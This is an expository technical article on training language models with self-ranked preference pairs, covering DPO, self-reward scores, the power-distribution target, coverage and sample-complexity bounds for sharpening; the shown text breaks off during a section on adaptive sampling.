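# Learning from self-generated preference pairs without external reward: sample complexity and coverage

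## What does it mean for a model to learn from pairs it ranks itself?

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model generates a response by drawing one at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next. Anyone with access to the model can also compute the probability it assigns to any given response, including one written by a person or another model.

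Developers first train a language model to predict the next token on a large body of text, then adjust its behaviour in shorter stages. Many of these later stages use preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, together with a record of which is better, and people usually supply that record. In self-rewarding training, the model generates both responses, and a score computed from the same model ranks them instead of a person. The ranked pair then becomes training data. The model at the start of this process is the base model, written π_base.

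### Preference pairs and DPO

The older way to use preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives higher numbers to the responses people preferred. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, the odds are even, and if it is 2, the response with the higher reward is preferred about 88% of the time.

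They then adjust the language model π to maximise

average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away. The number β sets the price of moving: a small β allows a large move. In ordinary RLHF the penalty has two uses. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. (In most of the theory of self-rewarding, that second effect is unwanted. Collapse onto the top-scoring response is the goal there, and β is accordingly small.)

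Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the objective above has a best solution in closed form, and one can rearrange that solution to express the reward through the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] + a term that depends on x alone.

The extra term is expensive, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the two models and the pair. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other one:

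loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_base(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_base(y_l|x)] ).

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

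### One round of self-training

Nothing in the DPO loss depends on who did the ranking, which is why self-training can reuse it unchanged. One round looks like this:

1. Draw a prompt x. It needs no reference answer.
2. Sample two responses, y and y′, from the base model.
3. Compute the model's own score for each, the self-reward r_self.
4. Update the model on the scored pair, and repeat over many prompts.

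Practical systems mostly keep just the winner and the loser in step 4 and apply standard DPO. The theory mostly keeps the size of the gap as well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse a squared loss that fits the model to the difference between the two scores:

( β log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π_base(y′|x)] − [r_self(y|x) − r_self(y′|x)] )².

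Reward-difference DPO uses a squared loss to fit the difference in self-reward between two responses. Suppose the base model gives y a probability of 2% and y′ a probability of 0.5%, and the self-reward is the logarithm of that probability. The scores then differ by log 4. At β = 1, the loss reaches zero once training has multiplied the ratio between the two probabilities by four, from 4:1 to 16:1. At β = 0.5, training has to multiply the ratio by sixteen, to 64:1. Standard DPO has no such minimum here, because a fixed score always ranks y above y′, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, whatever β is. This is a decent reason for a theorist to prefer the squared loss, where β determines how much the ratio should change.

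The round can also repeat with the trained model in place of the base model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies this loop with the same kind of squared loss, taking both the scores and the reference probabilities from the current model in each round.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response, log π_base(y|x). It takes one pass through the model and no extra prompt, and most of the theory uses it, though Huang and colleagues themselves call it "stylized". This reward tends to favour short responses because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. In their tests on grade-school maths problems with GPT-3.5, picking the most probable of many samples favoured short answers that left out the working, and accuracy fell.

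Dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens removes most of the bias toward short responses. It also changes what counts as best, since a long response made of predictable tokens can rank above a short one that the model is far more likely to produce.

Another family of scores relies on agreement. The model answers the same question several times, and a response scores well if many of the others reach the same final answer. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, build pairs this way for maths problems. They sample eight responses, take one with the most common answer as the winner and one with the rarest as the loser, and in the first round drop any problem where the top answer gets less than half the votes. Pairs with a wider vote margin get more weight in the loss. The rationale is that wrong solutions seldom reach the same answer.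 Voting also estimates the combined probability of all the derivations that lead to an answer, whereas log-probability scores one derivation at a time. This matters because a correct answer may have many possible derivations, each of them improbable. However, voting needs short final answers that can be matched and counted, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over essays.

The fourth option, which gave the practice its name, is to have the model grade its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompt the model to do this with a rubric worth up to five points. For each prompt, they sample four responses, average three gradings of each, pair the highest with the lowest (discarding ties) and train with DPO. They then repeat the process with the new model as both writer and judge. The method is attractive because a judge can grade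 any kind of text, but it looks weak on problems with a single correct answer. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models struggle to evaluate their own solutions to such problems, and Yuan and colleagues report no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning.

There are many other ways for a model to score its own responses. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts those for problems with checkable answers into two types. Certainty-based rewards estimate confidence from the model's probabilities, and ensemble-based rewards estimate it from agreement between samples. For example, the certainty-based reward "self-certainty" measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response.

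### What counts as outside help

Several well-known methods train a model on its own output but get their training signal from elsewhere. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), is the easiest to confuse with self-rewarding because its loss resembles DPO's and the model writes one response in each pair. The model's response is always treated as the loser, and the winner is a human-written response from an existing dataset. Training converges when the model's distribution matches that of the human responses.

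*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and is trained only on reasoning that ends in the correct answer. When it gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer as a hint and reasons backwards from it. The model writes the reasoning itself, but the choice of what to train on depends on an answer key, which contains information about the world.

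Real self-rewarding systems still use some outside information. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model, Llama 2 70B, on 3,200 human-written examples and on 1,630 grading examples that they had filtered for agreement with human rankings. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. Prasad and colleagues used no reference answers in the unsupervised version of their training, but for the maths tasks they chose a voting threshold and the best checkpoint by accuracy on problems with known answers. The theoretical setting is stricter, because the learner has only prompts and a base model.

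### How it could help at all

In the strict setting, no fact about the world enters the training loop. If nothing in the base model bears on who won a certain match, sampling and ranking cannot add the result. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Why, then, would anyone expect the trained model to be better?

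Huang and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that self-training offers a computational gain. On their account, the base model already contains "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out, and self-training makes it accessible. The gain depends on scoring a response being easier than finding one.

A toy example shows how scoring responses can be easier than finding the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete response that starts with A has probability 0.2. After B, one ending has probability 0.9, which gives that complete response the highest probability, 0.36. Picking the likeliest token at every step (greedy decoding) starts with A and so never finds this response, while random sampling finds it about one time in three. Comparing any two finished responses,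 however, takes only a couple of multiplications. For responses hundreds of tokens long, finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for every model, but scoring a given response still takes little compute. Training on scored pairs does some of the search in advance, so that a single sample is later more likely to be a high-scoring response.

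A response can score high without being good, for reasons that depend on the type of score. A log-probability score is exact by definition, but a probable response may not be correct. A judge's score is meant to measure correctness directly, but it is also an output of the model and can be wrong. According to He and colleagues' analysis, rewards based on certainty or agreement amplify the preferences a model already has. This works when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

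There is fairly direct evidence that models learn to judge, in the second sense, before they learn to generate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested during training whether the models could state each fact and whether they could tell if a proposed version of it was true. Every model learned to verify before it learned to generate, with a stretch of training in which verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same order on real facts that differ in how much people have written about them, from share prices down to old lottery numbers. However, when a model was retrained on a changed fact, it stated the new answer but still accepted the old one as true too, which would leave it little basis for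 ranking one above the other.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the advantage in the form that self-training needs. They had a model produce 128 responses per question and score each one, then compared the accuracy of the high scorers with that of the full set. For small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the gain was zero or negative under nearly every scoring method, although these models answered some questions correctly. Most models also showed no gain on information retrieval.

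That last result seems to conflict with the head start in verifying facts. The source of the candidate answers may partly explain this. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates in their tests, whereas in self-training the model generates its own. A model that can recognise the right answer but almost never produces it rarely gets the chance to rank it first.

### What the theory counts

Scaling arguments about training on self-ranked pairs need two conditions: the base model must already put useful probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives both for the closely related method of rewarding low entropy. The sample bounds concern the first condition, since they take the self-reward as given and count how many samples are needed to learn the responses it ranks highest.

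In Huang and colleagues' framework, the learner cannot look inside the base model, but it can draw n prompts, sample N responses to each, and see the probability of each sampled response. The sample complexity is the total number of responses, m = n × N, where N is 2 for training on pairs. In most of statistics, sample complexity measures scarce data. Here the samples require no human effort, so m is better read as a measure of computation, and it is a lower bound on the running time of any method that works this way.

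The model class, Π, is the set of candidate models that training can return, for instance every model a given network can express under some setting of its weights. Realizability is the assumption that Π contains the target model, the one training is meant to produce. Learning theory routinely makes this assumption, but it may fail here because the target model has to give the top-scoring response directly. Finding that response can be very hard, so a network of fixed size may not be able to do it for every prompt.

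Coverage is the probability that the base model gives the response it is supposed to learn. If that probability is 1 in 20, the response turns up about once in every twenty samples. If it is 1 in a million, almost none of the pairs the model ranks will contain it, and even a flawless ranking of the rest never compares it with another response.

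## What model does this training converge to?

With unlimited pairs and perfect optimisation, training eventually includes every response the base model can produce, however rare. Coverage then stops mattering, and a little algebra gives the final model.

### A power of the base model

Take the RLHF objective from the previous section and use the self-reward log π_base(y|x) as the reward. The KL penalty is the average of log π(y|x) minus the average of log π_base(y|x), both over responses from π, so it contains a second copy of the reward. For one prompt, collecting terms turns the objective into

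(1 + β) · average of log π_base(y|x) + β · H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of π, the average of −log π(y|x), which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more responses. The first term is highest when all the probability sits on the mode. Only the entropy term opposes this, and its weight is β.

The best compromise has a closed form. Define the target model as

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x),

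where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first part does not depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique maximum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the same proof for an arbitrary reward r, where the solution is proportional to π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With a log-probability reward the exponential becomes another power of π_base.

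For example, suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 0.5, each probability is raised to the power 3, which gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. These add up to 0.1, and dividing by that sum gives 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01.

| β | Power | First response (the mode) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
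| 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The target model ranks responses in the same order as the base model, because raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order. If the base model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than a right one, the ratio between the two probabilities is even larger in the target model.

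How quickly the mode takes over depends mainly on its lead over the runner-up. If the top two probabilities were 0.36 and 0.34 instead of 0.4 and 0.3, the mode would reach only 0.65 at β = 0.1. The mode's own probability matters much less. Write p for that probability, and suppose the mode is at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other response. Under the target model, the odds against the mode are then at most

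((1 − p)/p) · (1 + γ)^(−1/β).

Even if p is one in a million, a lead of a third (γ = 1/3) and β = 0.01 are enough to raise the mode's probability above 0.999999. The mode's rarity is therefore not much of an obstacle for the target itself, but it becomes one when training has to find the mode by sampling.

### Why the loss reaches zero there

Reward-difference DPO does not optimise this objective directly. Its squared loss is zero on a pair when β log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] differs between the two responses by the same amount as their self-rewards. For the target model, this quantity equals the self-reward, log π_base(y|x), minus β log Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference, and the loss is zero on every possible pair.

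π_β has zero squared loss on every pair, so it minimises the loss on any set of pairs. Whether it is the only minimiser depends on the pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data. Their squared loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two sampled responses but not the probability of the third, so infinitely many models fit perfectly. The same problem arises here when a finite set of pairs leaves out some responses, because only the network's tendency to generalise constrains its behaviour on them. If pairs are drawn endlessly from the base model, every response eventually appears and π_β is the only minimiser.

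### Win/lose labels

With the win/lose labels that most practical systems use, what training converges to depends on the labelling rule.

Suppose first that the system draws each label at random by the Bradley–Terry rule, with log π_base as the reward. The probability that y beats y′ is then π_base(y|x) / (π_base(y|x) + π_base(y′|x)), so in the example the first response beats the fourth 80% of the time. Over many such labels, the standard DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied win probability is also 80%. This requires the same difference in log-ratios that made the squared loss zero, so the target is again π_β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove more generally that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the labels follow Bradley–Terry.

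But a self-ranking system normally declares the higher-scoring response the winner every time. With random labels, a very wide gap between the log-ratios produces a high loss in the 20% of cases where the fourth response wins. If the first response always wins, widening the gap always reduces the loss, so the gap grows without limit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when there are two responses and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the other zero probability, whatever the penalty weight. They also trained small models on a dataset that contained each pair of three responses once, with labels that followed a single ranking. DPO converged to the top response at every penalty weight tested. A fixed self-reward also ranks responses consistently, apart from ties, so their toy experiment is close to self-ranking.

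They describe this as overfitting, since the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point. It is less of a problem for sharpening, because π_β concentrates on the mode anyway as β falls to zero. In practice, though, β no longer controls how far the model moves. That depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so a developer who wants to keep some variety has to stop training early.

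Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), trains the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed value, 1/(2β), on every pair. This makes β effective again but changes the target, which is now proportional to π_base(y|x) · exp(w/β), where w is the share of base-model samples that y outranks, counting a tie as half. This works well in the four-response example, where the mode gets a probability of about 0.98 at β = 0.1. But if the best responses each have a probability of about one in a million, their values of w differ by only about a millionth, so IPO favours the upper end of the ranking as a whole and hardly separates the mode from the runner-up.

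### When a model counts as sharpened

At any positive β the mode gets less than all of the probability, so the theory needs a standard for getting close enough. Huang and colleagues write y\*(x) for the mode and define a model π̂ as (ε, δ)-sharpened if

the probability, over randomly drawn prompts x, that π̂(y\*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ is at least 1 − ε.

A (0.1, 0.05)-sharpened model, for example, gives the mode at least 95% probability on at least 90% of prompts, and its behavior on the rest is unrestricted. In the four-response example, the target at β = 0.1 meets the definition with δ = 0.05, while the target at β = 0.5 meets it only with δ of 0.36 or more. If several responses tie for the highest probability, the definition uses their combined probability. A looser version also accepts responses whose probability is within a chosen factor of the highest. Both versions compare the trained model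 only with the base model, so neither requires the mode to be a correct answer.

A fairly large δ can be good enough, because greedy decoding does the rest. Huang and colleagues prove that if a model gives one response more than half of the probability, picking the likeliest token at every step recovers that response. The proof is short:

1. The first h tokens of the response, taken together, have at least the probability of the whole response, because every draw of the whole response also begins with them. So their probability is above 1/2.
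2. That probability is the conditional probability of token h given the earlier tokens, multiplied by the probability of the earlier tokens. The second factor is at most one, so the conditional probability must be above 1/2 too.
3. No other token can also have a conditional probability above 1/2 at that step. Greedy decoding therefore picks the right first token, and by the same reasoning the right token at every later step.

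Greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the mode when the mode's probability is below one half. Suppose the first token is B with probability 0.49, followed by a single certain ending, or A with probability 0.51, followed by a hundred equally likely endings. The mode starts with B and has probability 0.49, but greedy decoding starts with A. Training until the mode's probability is just above one half therefore matters, and β = 0.5 is small enough to achieve this in the four-response example.

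### Why lowering the temperature is not the same

Lowering the sampling temperature is a similar but not identical operation that requires no training. Most systems that serve language models have a temperature setting, which raises each next-token probability to a power α (the temperature is 1/α) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so raising each one to the power α would raise the whole product to the power α if there were no rescaling at each token.

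*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that low temperature normalises separately at each token, while the power distribution normalises once over complete responses. The toy example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The first token is A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). Three endings are equally likely after A, and one ending has probability 0.9 after B. Assume that B has just one other ending and that α = 3, which corresponds to β = 0.5.

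| | Base model | Whole response to the power 3 | Each token to the power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token is A | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| The mode (B and its likely ending) | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Sharpening whole responses nearly doubles the probability of the mode, whereas lowering the temperature reduces it.

Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token is proportional to its base probability to the power α, multiplied by a factor F that low-temperature sampling leaves out. F is the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of everything that could follow that token. After A, F is 3 × (1/3)³, or about 0.11. After B, it is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. Computing F exactly means summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for long responses. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives this kind of decomposition, a low-temperature distribution with a scaling factor,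 along with bounds on the error from approximating it.

According to Karan and Du (2025) in *Reasoning with Sampling*, the power distribution favours tokens with few but likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. They argue that the power distribution's preference is valuable for reasoning, because a plausible early token can commit the model to a line of argument with no good way to finish.

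The practical difference seems to vary by task. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) compares low-temperature sampling with samplers that approximate the power distribution more closely, using models without further training. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, one Qwen base model scored 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with the more faithful sampler. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap disappeared. The paper also finds that as the power rises toward strong sharpening, it becomes less likely that at least one of several samples is correct. A mild power of 1.5, equivalent to β = 2, made this more likely.

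### Two obstacles to reaching the target

The target model exists in theory for every base model, but training may not be able to produce it. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which training has difficulty doing so.

In the first construction the difficulty is finding the mode. It encodes max-cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Max-cut is NP-hard. For a graph with v vertices, they build a simple model that writes v + 2 tokens, each either +1 or −1:

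- The first v tokens are fair coin flips, and each one assigns a vertex to a group.
- The next token is +1 with a probability that rises with the number of edges between the groups. For a triangle, separating one vertex from the other two cuts two of the three edges and gives a probability of about 98%. Keeping all three together gives about 0.0006%.
- The last token is almost certainly +1 if the token before it was +1. Otherwise it is another coin flip.

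Every division of the vertices has the same probability, 2^(−v), so the probabilities of the last two tokens determine the mode. A response that does not end in two +1s has probability at most half of 2^(−v). If the graph has an odd number of edges, which one can assume without making max-cut any easier, the best division cuts more than half of them, and the response that follows this division with two +1s has a probability above that bound. The mode therefore encodes a maximum cut. Sampling from this model and computing the probability of a given response are both quick, but a quick method for finding the mode of every such model would solve max-cut.

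The same construction also has very poor coverage, with the mode's probability below one in 10^30 for 100 vertices. The sample bounds avoid this hardness by assuming better coverage, since ordinary sampling soon finds a mode with reasonable probability. The architecture is not the obstacle, since it could easily output the best division with near certainty if someone supplied that division.

In the second construction, a handful of samples is enough to find the mode, but the architecture cannot give it a probability above one half. Responses are two tokens long, from a vocabulary of n words. The network represents word 1 and word 2 identically when choosing the first token, so it always gives them equal probability. After word 1, all n words are equally likely. After word 2, the model almost always writes word 1. With suitable weights, the response "word 2, word 1" has a probability close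 to one half, while every other response has a probability of order 1/n.

A sharpened model would have to start with word 2 more than half the time. This is impossible because, for any setting of the weights, the model starts with word 1 and word 2 with equal probability. Lowering the temperature doesn't break the tie either. No model in the class is therefore (ε, δ)-sharpened for δ below 1/2, since there is only one prompt and so no other on which to succeed. Realizability, the assumption that the model class contains the target, fails here. The problem arises once responses have two tokens and the choice of the first has to reflect what can follow. With single-token responses, multiplying all the weights by 1 + 1/β gives π_β exactly.

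A real network learns its own features and would probably not confuse two words this completely, but it could still have trouble matching π_β. To do so, it has to produce the effect of F at every token, in one pass, without computing the sum over continuations that defines F. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 sampled responses to each prompt. This method is simpler than DPO but also trains the model toward the mode. The trained model's responses were more probable under the base model, and its accuracy rose, but it did not fully match the results of drawing 50 samples at answer time and keeping the most probable. Limited capacity or imperfect optimisation could explain the shortfall.

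## How many samples does any method need?

The mode is so improbable in the max-cut example that sampling would practically never find it, whereas in the four-response example it turns up on two draws out of five. Most base models lie somewhere in between, and how much work training takes depends on where. Huang and colleagues measure that work by specifying what a learner may do with the base model and counting how many times it has to do it.

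### The sample-and-evaluate framework

As before, the learner samples N responses to each of n random prompts and sees their probabilities. We count this as m = n × N samples and don't count anything the learner does with the results afterwards, including training.

Under these rules, the learner can't choose its prompts, can't query the probability of a response it didn't sample, and has to use the same N for every prompt. A developer with the model's weights has none of these restrictions. But the restrictions make it possible to prove that sharpening requires many queries. Proving that every possible program needs a long time is usually infeasible, but counting queries is feasible. Optimisation theorists similarly count how often an algorithm evaluates a function. Reward-difference DPO follows these rules, so a lower bound on m applies to it too.

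### The coverage coefficient

The bounds describe the base model by a single number:

C_cov = average over prompts x of 1/π_base(y\*(x)|x).

If the mode has probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to see it. C_cov is this expected number of draws, averaged over prompts. A prompt like the four-response example, where p is 0.4, contributes 2.5 to the average. If several responses tie for the mode, p is again their combined probability.

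Long responses can make this number enormous. Suppose every token of a 100-token mode has a conditional probability of at most 0.9. The whole response then has a probability of at most 0.9^100, and the waiting time is at least 37,000 draws. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses this kind of calculation to show how a hesitant model ends up with poor coverage. (Its "policy condition number" is C_cov under another name.)

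Because C_cov averages waiting times, a few hard prompts can dominate it. Compare two base models:

- Model A gives the mode a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt, so its C_cov is 100.
- Model B gives the mode a probability of 1/2 on 99% of prompts and 1 in 10,000 on the remaining 1%. Its C_cov is about 102.

If failure on 1% of prompts is acceptable, model B needs only a few draws per prompt, while model A needs hundreds. Both models have the same C_cov, so any guarantee stated in terms of C_cov has to hold for the worst base model with that value.

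The looser standard of sharpening also accepts responses almost as probable as the mode. Its coefficient is never larger than C_cov and can be much smaller, because many responses may be acceptable.

### The lower bound

Suppose the learner knows a list Π of possible base models but not which of them it is facing. It succeeds if the trained model gives the mode more than half of the probability on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, on average over the luck of the draws. This is the level at which greedy decoding recovers the mode. Huang and colleagues prove that for any C, ε and whole number d, there is a list Π on which C_cov is at most of order C, yet any learner that succeeds for every model on the list needs

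m ≥ constant × C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))).

For this list, log|Π| is of order d · (1 + log(C/ε)), so the logarithms cancel and the bound is of order d · C/ε². The result also covers methods designed to work with any self-reward, since log-probability is one such self-reward.

The proof builds the list from two kinds of prompt:

- One easy prompt has probability 1 − 16ε and a single certain response.
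- There are d rare prompts, which share the remaining probability of 16ε equally. Each has M possible responses, with M of order C/ε. One favoured response has probability 2/M, and each of the others has slightly less than 1/M.

Each rare prompt has one favoured response, which can be any of its M responses independently of the other prompts, so there are M^d possible base models. The rare prompts contribute 16ε × M/2 to the coverage coefficient, which is of order C, and the easy prompt contributes less than one, so the coefficient has the intended size.

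Seeing the probabilities helps the learner very little here. If the learner draws the favoured response, its probability of 2/M identifies it immediately. Any other draw only rules out one candidate.

The cost follows by counting:

1. On a rare prompt, the favoured response takes M/2 draws on average to appear, which is of order C/ε. This gives the first factor of 1/ε.
2. The learner can't choose its prompts, so only a fraction 16ε of its samples go to rare ones. The total has to be 1/(16ε) times what the rare prompts need, which gives the second factor of 1/ε.
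3. The learner has to solve the d rare prompts separately, which gives the factor d.

For example, suppose ε = 0.01 and there are 1,000 rare prompts with 1,000 responses each. The rare prompts have a total probability of 16%, and C_cov is about 81. The learner is allowed to fail on 1% of all prompts, so it has to solve about 15 out of every 16 rare ones. That takes roughly 1,400 draws on each rare prompt, or 1.4 million draws across all of them. But 84% of the learner's samples go to the easy prompt, which it solves after one draw, so it needs nearly nine million samples in total.

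A rigorous proof also has to rule out lucky guesses. At least half the time, a given rare prompt receives at most twice its average number of samples. If that number is a small enough fraction of M, then at least half the time the favoured response and some other response both remain unseen. The learner then has no better than an even chance of guessing which of the two is favoured. Multiplying the three probabilities, each at least 1/2, gives a failure rate of at least 1/8 on rare prompts, or at least 2ε over all prompts, which is twice the allowed rate.

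*Why Self-Rewarding Works* states essentially the same bound in terms of the failure rate for a fixed number of samples m. In the worst case, a single round of training fails on a share of prompts at least of order √(C_cov · log|Π|/m), up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten can therefore take a hundred times as many samples.

The proof of the 1/ε² bound picks a new base model for each ε, so this rate need not apply to any particular base model. As ε shrinks, the rare prompts become rarer and harder while C_cov stays the same. This doesn't happen for model A above, where every prompt is equally hard. Huang and colleagues quantify the effect of rare, hard prompts with a family of stricter coefficients, which average the p-th power of the waiting time and then take the p-th root. A larger p gives more weight to very hard prompts. With a limit on the p-th coefficient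 instead of C_cov, the lower bound grows only as 1/ε^(1 + 1/p), so p = 2 gives 1/ε^1.5, and a very large p gives almost 1/ε.

### Best-of-N fine-tuning

The bound would be of limited interest if every real method did far worse. One very simple method nearly matches it. Huang and colleagues call it SFT-Sharpening (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), and it has three steps:

1. Draw n prompts and sample N responses to each.
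2. For each prompt, keep the response with the highest probability under the base model.
3. Fine-tune on the kept responses, by choosing the model in Π that gives them the highest likelihood.

The target of this training is the distribution of the kept response, which differs slightly from the power distribution that DPO aims for. In the four-response example, five draws miss the mode with probability 0.6^5, so the best-of-5 distribution gives it about 92%. The size of the mode's lead doesn't matter, because once the mode is in the batch, it wins by any margin. (The guarantee for DPO does depend on the lead.)

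The guarantee assumes that Π contains the best-of-N distribution. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the trained model is then (ε, δ)-sharpened after

m = O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δε²) )

samples, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The proof splits the error in two.

The first part concerns whether the batch contains the mode. Pick a cutoff K and set aside the prompts on which the mode has a probability below 1/K. These are the prompts with a waiting time above K, and since the average waiting time is C_cov, they can make up at most a fraction C_cov/K of the total. (This is Markov's inequality.) On every other prompt, N = K · log(2/δ) draws all miss the mode with probability at most

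(1 − 1/K)^N ≤ e^(−N/K) = δ/2.

Setting K to a constant times C_cov/ε keeps the abandoned prompts within the allowance.

The second part concerns how well fine-tuning on n kept responses reproduces the best-of-N distribution. A standard result on maximum likelihood bounds the error in squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√a − √b)² over all responses, where a and b are a response's probabilities under the two distributions. Averaged over prompts, the distance between the trained model and its target is at most 2 log(|Π|/ρ)/n. If the target misses the mode on a prompt with probability at most δ/2 but the trained model misses it with probability at least δ, the distance on that prompt is at least (√δ − √(δ/2))², or about 0.09δ. Dividing the average bound by this minimum shows that the share of such prompts is at most about 23 · log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn). To keep this share below ε, n has to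 be of order log(|Π|/ρ)/(δε), and multiplying this by N gives the bound.

If C_cov = 100, ε = 0.1 and the constants are set to one, the cutoff K is 1,000. Each prompt then needs about 1,000 draws, or about 3,000 with the factor log(2/δ) at δ = 0.1. This is ten times what model A would need, where the mode has a probability of 1 in 100 on every prompt. The extra draws cover the possibility that the waiting time is nearly 1,000 on a tenth of all prompts, which is compatible with an average of 100 and can't be ruled out in advance. Halving ε doubles both the draws per prompt and the number of prompts, so the total quadruples.

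Up to logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds depend on C_cov, log|Π| and ε in the same way. The two uses of Π are comparable because each base model in the hard class has exactly one best-of-N distribution, so a class of the same size can contain all of these distributions. Best-of-N fine-tuning is in this sense minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a much better worst-case guarantee. The lower bound doesn't account for the factor 1/δ, because it concerns only success at the one-half level. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this factor can be removed, but they doubt that the answer matters much in practice, because greedy decoding needs no higher level than one half.

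The term log|Π| is harder to interpret for a real network. It arises because every candidate model has some chance of fitting the sample by luck, and the number of prompts needed to rule this out grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. At ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about a trillion prompts. Huang and colleagues got gains from fine-tuning on the prompts of ordinary benchmarks, so the count of settings must greatly overstate how much the network has to learn. The bound is more useful for predicting how the number of prompts scales than for estimating the number itself.

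They also tested the scaling in N by fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on competition maths problems with N = 10, 25 and 50. A larger N modestly raised the accuracy of the trained model's responses and their log-probability under the base model. This is the predicted direction, but three values of N for one model are limited evidence.

Instead of training, one can draw N responses to each question as it arrives. For a single prompt, log(1/ρ)/p draws are enough to find the mode with probability 1 − ρ, where p is the mode's probability under the model. This requires no assumption about the model class. If p is 1 in 100, about 300 draws give 95% confidence. Training requires N draws on each of n prompts, but the trained model then needs only one response per prompt. Ignoring the compute used for fine-tuning itself, training therefore takes less compute overall once the model has answered more than about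 n prompts.

### Stopping early on easy prompts

In the nine-million-sample example, most of the budget went to a prompt that the learner had already solved. The obvious remedy is to let N vary. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of best-of-N fine-tuning that keeps sampling on a prompt until the number of draws k satisfies

k ≥ log(2/δ) / (highest probability seen so far).

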